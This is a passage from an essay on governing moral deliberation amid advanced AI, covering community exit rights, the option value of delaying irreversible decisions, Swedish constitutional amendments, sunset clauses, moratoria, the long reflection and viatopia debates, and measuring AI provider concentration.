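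When separated communities meet again, either may have become hostile, and the other may be unable to tell. Suppose two communities meet after thirty years apart, each with its own powerful AI systems. One presents an argument that changed its members' minds about the treatment of animals. The other has to decide whether the argument is a moral discovery or propaganda, and it can't examine the argument without being exposed to it. Refusing to listen would be safe, but the second community would miss what the first had learned.

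Christiano suggested some remedies that he called exotic. The groups could share details of their history, or members of each could join new communities whose origins both sides trust. He expected the process to be messy and did not claim to have solved the problem. Records can be forged, and a community's members may sincerely believe something that a manipulator persuaded them of years earlier.

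Regular contact would reduce the problem. Communities that exchange visitors every year only have to judge one year's changes at a time, and the visitors can notice when people become afraid to speak. Christiano observed, about a related problem, that parties would do better to agree to respect each other before they know which will be more powerful. Communities could similarly settle the terms of reunion before they part, including what records they will keep and who may inspect them. A hostile community could break that agreement, but turning away the inspectors would at least alert the others.

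### Who is free to leave?

The most serious objection to independent communities is that they can oppress their own members. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has argued that, even so, outsiders should not force a community to adopt liberal rules as long as its members are free to leave. His position has some appeal for a society worried about shared error, because a government that could reshape any community it thought mistaken would spread its own mistakes to all of them.

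The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people a community treats worst are often the least able to leave it. A girl may receive little education, marry young, and learn from childhood that her place is inside the community. A law that lets her leave will not help much if she has no money and knows nobody outside.

It is difficult to judge from the outside how free a community's members are. Among the Amish, for example, EBSCO's *Amish Culture* reports that between 80 and 90 percent of young people eventually choose to stay. Most may find the life good, but the high rate is poor evidence of that because those who leave may lose their families. Amish America describes excommunication and shunning as key factors in the church's high retention, and Ems writes that shunning can be devastating.

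The law can protect the wages and savings of people who leave a community, and their access to their children. Public bodies can fund housing and training for them. This help makes leaving more realistic without telling the community what to believe. No law can make people remain friends with someone who has left, though, and a community has some right to decide whom it associates with. Help with leaving also doesn't protect people who want to stay and change the rules. They need a safe way to object, such as a secret ballot or an outside body that hears complaints.

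Children need more protection, because they don't choose their community. Amish young people do formally choose whether to be baptised, after a period called *rumspringa*, generally between the ages of 16 and 21, when they socialise away from home. But few have attended school beyond the eighth grade, and Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church* explains that unbaptised youth must wait outside while members review the Ordnung. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state could not compel Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children's own wishes mattered too.

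No child chooses an upbringing, and no upbringing is neutral, including one spent asking a commercial assistant about everything. Defenders of these communities can fairly say this to anyone who demands a neutral childhood, but it doesn't justify keeping children from learning what they would need to leave. A reasonable minimum would include literacy, practical skills, knowledge that other ways of life exist, and an adult outside the community whom they can contact. Some communities would struggle to survive even this minimum, and a society that insists on it is imposing a value of its own.

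Finally, separation can allow errors to persist. Christiano conceded that competition now helps remove some dysfunctional habits of thought, and that groups insulated from it might stay wrong indefinitely. He suggested that safer kinds of competition could continue, such as states competing to be good places to live. That competition depends on people being free to leave, and those who leave can tell others what was wrong. The slave states suppressed both the competition and the criticism by recapturing people who had escaped. In such a case, waiting for the community to correct itself would be indefensible, and outsiders have to enforce the right to leave even though they may themselves be wrong about much else.

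## Which decisions should be slowed, and how?

Independent communities can correct one another's mistakes only while those mistakes can still be reversed. Slowing a society's irreversible decisions gives people more time to find better arguments before acting, and in the 1970s economists worked out how much that time is worth.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should decide what to do with land whose value it doesn't yet know. Their example, as the legal scholar Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for visitors or open to loggers. If they kept it, they could still log it later, but logging it would be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher argued that anyone weighing an irreversible decision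 should subtract the value of the options it closes off. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

An example shows why averages mislead. Suppose a country is considering whether to give AI systems a permanent right to vote. The step is worth 100 if the values behind it are right and −120 if they are wrong, and citizens think there is a 60 percent chance that they are right. Acting now is worth

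0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

This is better than nothing, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

The country could instead wait ten years, at a cost of 10. If by then people know the answer, they will take the step only if it is right, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50

If they learn nothing, they will take the step anyway, having lost 10, which leaves 2. Waiting is therefore worth 50s + 2(1 − s), where s is the chance that it settles the question. That exceeds 12 only when s is above 10/48, or about 21 percent.

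The 48 is the expected loss that knowledge would let them avoid, 0.4 × 120. This is the option value, meaning what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Many economists call it quasi-option value, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, because "option value" already had another meaning in their field. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general reason why it is never negative. For any two choices with uncertain values A and B,

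E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left side is what people can expect if they learn first and then choose, and the right side is what they can expect if they choose now. In the example, these are 60 and 12.

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because people learn while they wait. What they learn must also be able to change their decision. The step in the example breaks even when the chance of being right is 120/220, or about 55 percent. If ten years of research would move people's estimate from 60 percent to either 56 or 64, they would take the step in both cases, so the research would not help them decide.

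Moral questions often don't meet this condition. Research might show whether AI systems have feelings, but it might not show whether having feelings entitles anyone to a vote. And if everybody spends the ten years consulting one assistant, they may become more confident without learning anything, as people do in Qiu and colleagues' model. For a waiting period to help, people need to inquire independently while it lasts.

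Some evidence also comes only from acting. The Quakers learned things about living without slaves that nobody could have learned by waiting. If taking the step would show the country whether it was right, and undoing a mistake would keep the total loss below 25, acting at once would be better than waiting, even if waiting were certain to settle the question. This is an argument for small trials that people can end, such as one town giving an AI system a vote on its council for two years.

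Few studies have estimated how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest properly. Similarly, whose interests people count in a moral decision probably matters more than when they decide.

### A test for irreversibility

In one sense every decision is irreversible, so a rule that slowed all irreversible decisions in this sense would slow everything. Sunstein gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon again. Outside such trivial cases, reversibility is usually a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, judges it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything could replace what people have lost.

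Asking first who could undo a decision helps protect collective reflection. Damage to farmland, for example, may be permanent for a village but reversible for a national government that has the means to restore it.

One should then ask what burdens undoing the decision would impose, and on whom. The colonial legislatures ended the apprenticeship system in 1838, under pressure from London, but the freed people had already lost four years to unpaid work.

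The last question is whether the decision removes the people or powers that could undo it. A tax cut leaves in place all the voters who might want the tax back. A law that postpones elections, closes courts or strips critics of citizenship removes some of the means of opposing it, even if a future parliament could repeal it quickly. Giving AI systems the vote could have a similar effect. If they can be copied easily, they might soon outnumber human voters, who could then no longer reverse the decision if they regretted it.

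American law contains a version of this test. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts require them to do so before committing the resources. A government could likewise require officials to state publicly, before making a decision about AI, who could reverse it and how. Officials could still go ahead whatever the statement said, but critics would have specific claims to dispute.

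Irreversible decisions are not always bad, or even important. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible. Some of the best decisions are also hard to undo, such as giving women the vote, because any government that wanted to take it away had to face women voters at the next election. The test can identify decisions that need more scrutiny, but people still have to judge whether a decision is good and what a delay would cost.

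### Two votes and an election

Sweden slows changes to its constitution by making its parliament, the Riksdag, pass them twice in identical words, with an election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the rule is meant to allow time for reflection and make sure that people have thought through the consequences. By the end of the 2022–2026 term, seven sets of amendments were waiting for a second vote.

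One Swedish constitutional change made abortion a constitutional right and allowed laws that restrict freedom of association for organisations involved in serious crime or revoke the citizenship of some people with dual nationality. Parliament first voted on it on 20 May 2026 and voted again on 11 November, after the September election, according to Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026). The second vote passed 292 to 51, according to UA.News' *Swedish parliament approves constitutional change on dual nationals' citizenship*, which relays a report by The Local.

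The two votes were less than six months apart, a short time to reflect on who may lose their citizenship. The Riksdag also couldn't use what it learned in that time to improve the text, because the wording had to stay the same. And the package forced parties to accept or reject unrelated changes together. Edlund reports in *Rödgrön splittring om återkallande av medborgarskap* that the Left Party and the Greens largely supported the protection of abortion but voted against the package because of the other amendments. The Riksdag would have learned more about what its members and their voters had concluded if it had voted on each subject separately.

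The citizenship amendment is also relevant to the last part of the irreversibility test, because people who lose their citizenship lose their vote in national elections. They may be few, and nobody will lose citizenship under the amendment until the Riksdag passes an ordinary law, which a later majority could repeal. Repealing the amendment itself would again take two votes and an election.

The Swedish rule stops a temporary majority from rewriting the constitution before voters can vote that majority out, but it doesn't ensure that voters use the interval to reconsider. If most of them ask the same few AI assistants about the amendments, the second parliament may repeat the first one's mistake with a new mandate from voters.

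The Riksdag has also moved to require a larger majority. Half the members have been enough in both votes, but a proposal approved in October 2025 would require two-thirds in the second (Riksdag, 2025). That is 233 of the 349 members, so 117 could block a change. The citizenship package would have passed under either rule. The Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts* presents the change as strengthening institutional protection of the rule of law. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, disagreed and asked for a referendum, but lost by 257 votes to 70. *Bara SD röstade ja till folkomröstning*, from the right-wing news site Fria Tider, quotes the party's objection that the rule would in practice give the Social Democrats a veto over whatever an elected majority wanted.

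The objection is partly right. A supermajority rule lets any large enough minority block a change, whether to protect the courts or its own privileges. The rule is easier to defend when it applies only to steps that reduce people's ability to change course. Another pending amendment, in the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness*, applies it this way. The Riksdag would need a qualified majority to give the government special powers in a crisis, but could revoke them at any time.

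### Delaying chambers and expiry dates

In 1911 the British Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most bills, and since 1949 the Lords have been able to delay an ordinary bill for only about a year. They kept their veto over any bill to extend a parliament's life beyond five years. That exception makes sense because such a bill would let politicians postpone the election that could remove them.

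The Lords' record on moral questions gives less reason for confidence. In 1998 the House of Commons voted to give gay men the same age of consent as everyone else. The Lords resisted, and the change became law only in 2000, without the Lords' approval. The delay gave people time to reconsider, but the Commons had no new facts to weigh, and the wait harmed gay teenagers.

A sunset clause, by contrast, makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the burden falls on those who want to keep the law. Britain ended hanging for murder this way. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years in 1965, and both houses made the change permanent in December 1969. Parliament was testing the reversible option, since it could bring hanging back but couldn't undo an execution. Members who weren't sure about abolition could vote for the trial.

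The United States used sunset clauses for some of the surveillance powers that Congress granted after the attacks of September 2001. Many were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the others. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency had used one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then replaced it with a narrower one. The expiry date guaranteed a vote, but legislators and the public had new information to consider only because of a leak. Sunset clauses for AI would need to come with access to records of what the systems had done.

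### Moratoria

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to join a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the following year and relaxed them as experience showed that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

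This pause met nearly all the conditions of the option-value argument. It was short and sacrificed little, and the main question was a factual one that the people involved knew how to investigate. The organisers largely left out moral questions, such as whether anyone should alter human genes, so we can infer little from the pause's success about how long people would need to settle those.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has lasted much longer. In 1988 governments agreed a treaty that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to join it. In 1991 the countries that govern the continent adopted a ban instead, which took effect in 1998. The ban has no expiry date, but it becomes easier to change in 2048, when a change will no longer need the agreement of every country with a vote. Even then, the ban continues unless binding rules on mining replace it. Doing nothing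 leaves the continent unmined, which is the right default if people can decide to mine later but can't undo the damage. The ban has held so far, but nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking it.

Scientists had less success in slowing heritable genome editing, which alters an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, a change that could not be reversed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

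The 1974 pause required a fairly small number of laboratories to hold back for a few months, whereas restraint on genome editing required everyone with a fairly common skill to hold back indefinitely. One person was enough to break it. Punishment afterwards may deter the next person, but prevention also requires control over something everyone needs for the experiment, such as clinics or equipment. Calls in 2026 to slow AI development face an even harder problem, because the companies involved have a great deal to gain from going first.

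### Promises that nobody can break

AI might create a new kind of irreversible decision. Today, someone who vows never to change their mind can still change it. A rich man who commits his fortune to a cause depends on trustees, who may interpret his wishes loosely and will eventually die. An AI system could manage the money for centuries, follow his instructions exactly, and refuse every request to reconsider, including his own. A community could use AI systems to block its current members and their children from seeing any argument against its beliefs.

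Christiano has described the ability to lock in a poor view as one of his largest concerns about AI once engineers have solved alignment. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he guessed that humanity would lose about 10 percent of its future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and that this ability was the main cause. He guessed that humanity would lose another 10 percent through failures that are harder to avoid. Dai expected humanity to lose more than half of that potential value through bad deliberation. Nobody has a way to check these guesses.

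Christiano was most inclined toward "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, but he didn't specify which. The law has some precedents. Courts in most countries will not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. English common law also limited how long a dead owner's instructions could tie up property, roughly to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. A similar rule might require any AI system acting on long-term instructions to let a living person or a court revise them after a fixed period.

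Banning all binding commitments would be a mistake. Two countries might disarm only if each could be sure the other would keep its word, and AI could help provide that assurance. A promise never to hear arguments against one's religion is a better candidate for restriction than a promise not to attack a neighbour, which leaves both sides free to change their minds about almost everything else. Commitments that bind people who never agreed to them are also better candidates, but the line is hard to draw because a peace treaty binds the signatories' grandchildren too.

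Restrictions also override the wishes of adults who want to be bound. A recovering gambler may sensibly want an assistant to refuse them money whatever they say later. A time limit on such commitments would keep much of the benefit, because the gambler could commit for five years and then choose again. Christiano suggested more generally that a society could lift temporary restrictions once people had shown that they could deliberate well. Whoever judged this would have considerable power over everyone still under restriction.

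### What slowness costs

Delaying a decision can itself do irreversible harm. Sunstein argues that anyone who tried to take precautions against every risk would have to rule out every option, including doing nothing. In climate policy, for example, greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait to learn more, but if governments act now, they spend money they can't recover.

The worked example also left out who would be harmed by delay. It set the harm from waiting at 10, but the citizens who made that estimate would not necessarily be the ones harmed. If AI systems can suffer and need the vote to protect themselves, ten years without it might harm them far more than that. Knowing the answer prevents at most 48 in harm, so if waiting caused 50, it would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to settle the question. Legislators who propose a delay should therefore have to estimate how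 much it will harm the people who have no say in it. Under that rule, the members who preferred gradual abolition in 1792 would have had to estimate how many people British ships would carry in the meantime.

Rules that slow decisions have also protected existing wrongs. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, and Southern senators blocked it by refusing to let the debate end. Lynching did not become a federal crime under that name until 2022.

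Those rules slowed the wrong decisions. Congress could have repealed an anti-lynching law at any time, but the deaths that occurred without one were permanent. A rule limited to decisions that fail the irreversibility test would not have covered the 1922 bill, but it could still be abused. Opponents of a reform have an incentive to claim that its effects will be permanent, as the planters did when they predicted that abolition would ruin the colonies. A court or another body independent of both sides would need to decide which measures the rule covered, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

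Finally, the slowing rule can become permanent. A simple majority of the Riksdag can adopt the two-thirds requirement in two votes, but because it would be part of the constitution, removing it would take two-thirds in the second vote. A majority of 175 could thus bind a later majority of 232. A fairer slowing rule would have to pass by the same margin it imposes, and would lapse unless a later parliament renewed it. The American clause on the slave trade protected a terrible wrong, but it had an end date, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day the Constitution allowed. The drawback of an end date is that a government that wants to do something rash can wait for it. The danger of permanence would be greatest with a long reflection, because any body strong enough to delay all of humanity's largest decisions could also delay its own abolition.

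## Should humanity postpone its largest decisions?

Sweden's constitutional rule delays a decision by months, and a sunset clause usually runs for a few years. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off its largest decisions for centuries or longer, until it knows much better what it ought to aim for.

### Centuries of thought

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity proceed in three phases. It would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction, or of any other disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. People would then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about.

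Safety comes first because even a modest risk adds up over the centuries. Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for the next thousand years. To have a 99 percent chance of avoiding one for ten thousand years, people would have to cut the risk to about one in 10,000 per century.

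*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages in which Ord explains that ordinary life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries. People would postpone only steps that could fix large parts of the future, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology. Ord guessed that it would be worth waiting for centuries or more, and longer still before settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. Before each step, people would need enough confidence in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at", but not a final answer. They could also work on the most urgent moral questions before humanity reached safety.

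William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, spoke in 2018 of perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. In another interview, he spoke of a million years. He compared this to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) pays more attention to institutions. It recommends keeping many different cultures, letting people move fairly freely between them, discouraging lying and brainwashing, and preventing any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest.

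The case for waiting is that it preserves option value. MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad, and if they settled the galaxy now, they might take those views with them.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing future suffering, thinks people overrate this argument because, if careful and modest altruists end up in control of the future, humanity will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He worries more about futures that go wrong before such people have any say, and a plan for what they should do once in charge does not help with those.

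MacAskill also considered telling advanced AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, but thought this would be reckless. He preferred to have AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements. People might hand over some of the decisions later, but gradually.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since made the idea more general. In January 2026, Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, in which he described viatopia as a stopping point that a society can reach on the way to a near-best future without yet knowing what that future will look like. He thinks that humanity, as it approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything), is in a similar position to people lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher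 ground even if they don't yet know where they ought to go.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims straight for it. Most past utopias now look dreadful. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives little guidance on questions such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser. Viatopians would pursue what is useful whatever people turn out to want, such as wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. They would also keep many futures possible and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but MacAskill now thinks the reflection might be short in calendar time, because superintelligent systems could do a lot of thinking quickly.

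A footnote gives a stricter definition: a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Taken literally, this includes a society with a 50 percent chance of the best outcome and a 50 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill surely doesn't intend that, since his list includes a very low risk of catastrophe. The list is therefore a better guide than the formula, which also relies on values that nobody could measure.

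Viatopia also leaves open who should hold power. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill argued for distributing power widely, because any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and hear few objections to them. He compared viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process for making decisions rather than a particular outcome. The Convention also shows the danger of excluding people from such a process, since those who suffered from the Constitution's clause on the slave trade had no part in writing it.

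### Steps for the near future

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes steps that governments could take much sooner, such as giving any major new law or institution a sunset clause of perhaps twenty years. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of nineteen years. If AI greatly speeds up events, twenty years may be far too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead lapse after computers have done a certain amount of work.

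MacAskill's main example of a temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. At first, its founders signed only interim agreements. They began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill admits that rivals may spend a great deal competing for influence as each renewal date approaches.

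MacAskill also wants better ways of making decisions together. Under plurality voting, each voter names one option and the most popular wins. Suppose 40 percent of voters want to settle other stars at once, 35 percent want to wait a century and 25 percent want to wait a thousand years. Settling at once wins, although 60 percent want to wait. Under approval voting, people may back every option they find acceptable, so the 60 percent could back both delays and defeat immediate settlement. Researchers have known about such methods for decades, but hardly any major institution uses them, because new voting rules change who has power. He therefore thinks the rules people choose early could last a very long time.

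Finally, he wants developers to speed up work on AI systems that support deliberation, such as fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers. An independent agency could rate how much each model helps its users form correct beliefs. This might improve all the models, but if every company trained its model to satisfy the same raters, the models might also adopt the raters' mistakes.

MacAskill acknowledges that AI could produce clever arguments for false claims faster than people can check them, but he guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He is thinking largely of governments, which may be slow to adopt AI because of distrust, privacy concerns and procurement rules. His guess is less convincing for the billion people who already consult an AI assistant every week.

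### Would the pause ever end?

In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Many people's small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Governments have to stop only a few exceptional events to prevent a nuclear war, but they would have to supervise almost everything to prevent all irreversible change for centuries. Hanson thinks this would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only kept humanity safe.

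He also did not expect such a regime to end on schedule. After centuries of discussion in a static world, many people might come to see that world as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

The best reply is that Ord would restrict only steps that could lock in much of the future, not all such change. He thought humanity could best reach safety with the bare minimum of binding international rules. A defender could add that many changes are hard to reverse but still reversible in principle, and that a long reflection could allow those. Hanson answered that whether a change counts as reversible depends on how much cost and coordination one will accept, and that if the limit is high enough, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible.

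The case for postponing a large decision depends largely on whether it is made separately from small ones. Somebody has to decide to launch a ship to another star, for example. But if couples are allowed to make a few minor changes to their children's genes, people may have redesigned humanity after ten generations without anyone ever deciding to. To postpone that, governments would have to control what every couple does, so Hanson's objection applies in full.

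MacAskill's renewal dates would ease the fear that the pause might never end. If the pause lapsed every twenty years unless a large majority renewed it, a small group could not prolong it. But a small group could still block renewal, and the countries most likely to try would be those that stood to gain most from moving first.

### Does safety require the decisions it should precede?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity cannot make itself safe without first making some of the decisions it wants to postpone. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, or one dominant power with all the nuclear weapons. A long reflection should consider whether to create either. MacAskill has suggested that the participants might be intellectually enhanced, but whether people should alter themselves in that way is also a question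 for the reflection. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the debate, notes that for reasons like these it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

Interim agreements offer a partial answer. States could give an international body power over nuclear weapons for twenty years at a time and decide at each renewal whether to continue. Such a body would protect the world less well than a permanent one, because a state that might need its weapons again would probably keep the means to rebuild them. People would therefore trade some safety for reversibility, but they could still have a good deal of both. Ord, who also recognised this tension, wrote that protecting humanity's future means locking in a commitment to avoid catastrophe, and suggested making that commitment very hard to overturn rather than absolute.

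Stocker also expects somebody to break the pause. A 10,000-year pause would span about 500 generations, and almost none of them would live to see the benefit. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain enough, a selfish group would go, and the more likely that seems, the less reason others have to wait. He concludes that once everybody understood this, the reflection would have no chance of being completed.

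This doesn't follow in every case. Suppose a country values a completed reflection at 100, going first at 60, and waiting while somebody else goes at 10. If the chance that all the others wait is p, then waiting is worth

100p + 10(1 − p)

which is more than 60 when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. A country that trusts the others will wait, and one that doesn't will go, so either expectation can fulfil itself. Only if going first is worth more than 100 will a country go however much it trusts the others. Over ten thousand years, some government would very probably see it that way, but over thirty years perhaps none would.

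Stocker doubts that the participants would find an answer even if they had the time. People in a long reflection would have their own society to defend, as Aristotle did. If they had become safe by creating and destroying vast numbers of conscious AI systems, for instance, they would have a motive to conclude that those systems didn't matter. Stocker also agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that real goods can conflict irreconcilably, so there may be no single best society to discover. MacAskill allowed for this, suggesting that people who could not resolve a disagreement might divide the universe between them, with some regions devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and others to pure bliss.

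### Would people reason worse without growth?

Other critics fear that the plan would lead to stagnation in practice. In trade, engineering and even war, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. If a society removed those pressures, ideas might spread because they are pleasant to believe or because they show loyalty to a group. And if the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they would use moral arguments to fight over who gets what.

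Neither Ord nor MacAskill clearly calls for an end to growth, and staying in the solar system would not end it soon. MacAskill notes that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could increase its energy use by 3 percent a year for another 700 years before it needed the sun's entire output. Over 10,000 years, though, its growth could not average more than about 0.2 percent a year. So growth could continue at the rate people are used to during a reflection of a few centuries, but not during the longer versions.

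The worry about reasoning is harder to dismiss. The abolitionists formed their convictions by fighting a wrong of their own time, and people with no urgent wrongs to fight might develop quite different values. Experiments in living could restore some of the pressure to abandon bad ideas, because people would leave communities that tried them. But *What We Owe the Future* also suggests that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming too populous, which could keep people out of the places they most wanted to join.

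Some of these critics would rather people reflect while expanding into space. That would preserve the pressure to understand the world, but settlers who took a mistake to another star would be hard to call back.

### A looser, faster or earlier reflection

Defenders have since revised the proposal. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, Ord has explained that he did not intend the long reflection as an exact programme, though he still wants something close to it. This answers the objection that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. It also leaves much less to disagree with, since almost everyone accepts that people should think carefully before making enormous decisions. But that principle doesn't determine which decisions should wait or for how long.

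The essay argues for a "deep reflection", a term Arel (2025) had used in *Viatopia and Buy-In* for a comprehensive examination of what should guide humanity's strategy. With AI doing much of the thinking, people might make more progress in a few years than they otherwise would in a thousand. To illustrate how much could depend on this reflection, the essay uses theories of population ethics, which compare futures that contain different people. Suppose a future contains a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, so they value this future at plus one trillion. Critical-level theorists subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 5, each life counts as −4, and they value the same future at minus four trillion.

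A reflection of a few years would be far easier to enforce than one of ten thousand. Stocker anticipated this reply and thought it the best available. He cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

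Speed has other limits. Copies of one AI system could produce a thousand years' worth of argument and share the same errors throughout, so their conclusions might deserve less trust than those from a much shorter argument among people who really disagree. Some moral evidence can't be hurried. A community that wants to know how children fare under a new way of life has to raise children that way, which takes about twenty years however fast its computers are.

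*An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a "Hasty Reflection"* proposes starting the reflection early instead, before humanity is safe. Economic and political pressure usually decides what happens, so anyone who wants moral conclusions to make a difference needs to reach them in time to campaign for them. Another deadline in the proposal is the settlement of other star systems, after which messages between them will take years to arrive and a proper conversation will be almost impossible. The proposal calls for organisations that would improve incentives in academic research, build coalitions with political parties and the media, and look for ways to communicate faster than light.

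Starting early is a good answer to Stocker, because people would have thought about world government before they needed to decide on one. It would divert some effort from preventing extinction, a drawback noted in the proposal. The larger problem is the proposal's goal of solving ethics and firmly installing the solution before settlers leave. If the solution were wrong, installing it would cause the lock-in that reflection is supposed to prevent. People could instead start the discussion now and, before anyone leaves, agree only on how distant settlements should treat one another.

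### What people could leave open

Christiano's proposal to decouple deliberation from competition would avoid a pause by letting competition continue while keeping it from shaping the results of deliberation. If humanity wants to postpone some decisions, the best candidates are distinct acts that others can see, that few actors can take, that could be delayed with little harm, and that would be nearly impossible to undo.

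Gradual changes to human biology can't be postponed like a single decision, because they consist of millions of private choices. Governments could forbid a few drastic steps, but otherwise they would have to correct mistakes as they appeared.

MacAskill would make decisions about the rights of AI systems explicitly temporary, but some of those rights are more urgent than others. Protection from suffering should come early, since people could later withdraw it if it turned out to be unnecessary. A trial of voting rights is harder to design, because somebody would have to decide beforehand whether the AI systems could vote on renewing it. They might outvote the humans if they were included, but excluding them would deny them a say on the question that concerned them most.

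The solar system's resources will be hard to leave alone, because someone may soon be able to profit from them. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* described a discussion of why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The discussion also covered the advantages of going first, such as getting scarce orbital slots. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. A limit might be more realistic than a pause. One of MacAskill's examples is a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the sun's output this century, which would leave everyone plenty of room to grow.

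The case for waiting is strongest for claims to resources beyond the solar system. Nearly all the resources that humanity could ever use are there, and nobody depends on them yet. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whoever seizes them first will keep them indefinitely. He relays Ord's suggestion that any new space law or treaty could make such claims conditional on international agreement, or permit travel beyond the solar system only for science. Governments would give up almost nothing by accepting such a clause now, and few would oppose it. But MacAskill expects that large-scale space settlement may be only a few years away by the time people realise it is coming, so governments would have to adopt the clause while it still seems unnecessary.

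## How could one AI provider's influence be limited?

Postponing a decision gives people time to think, but that time is less useful if most of them spend it consulting one company's assistant. Governments have long limited how much of a market or a country's news one company can control. To do the same for AI, they would first have to measure a provider's influence.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares in percent. If four AI providers have shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, the index is

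60² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 4,200

Five equal providers would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so the leader accounts for 3,600 of the 4,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even a market with five equal providers would qualify.

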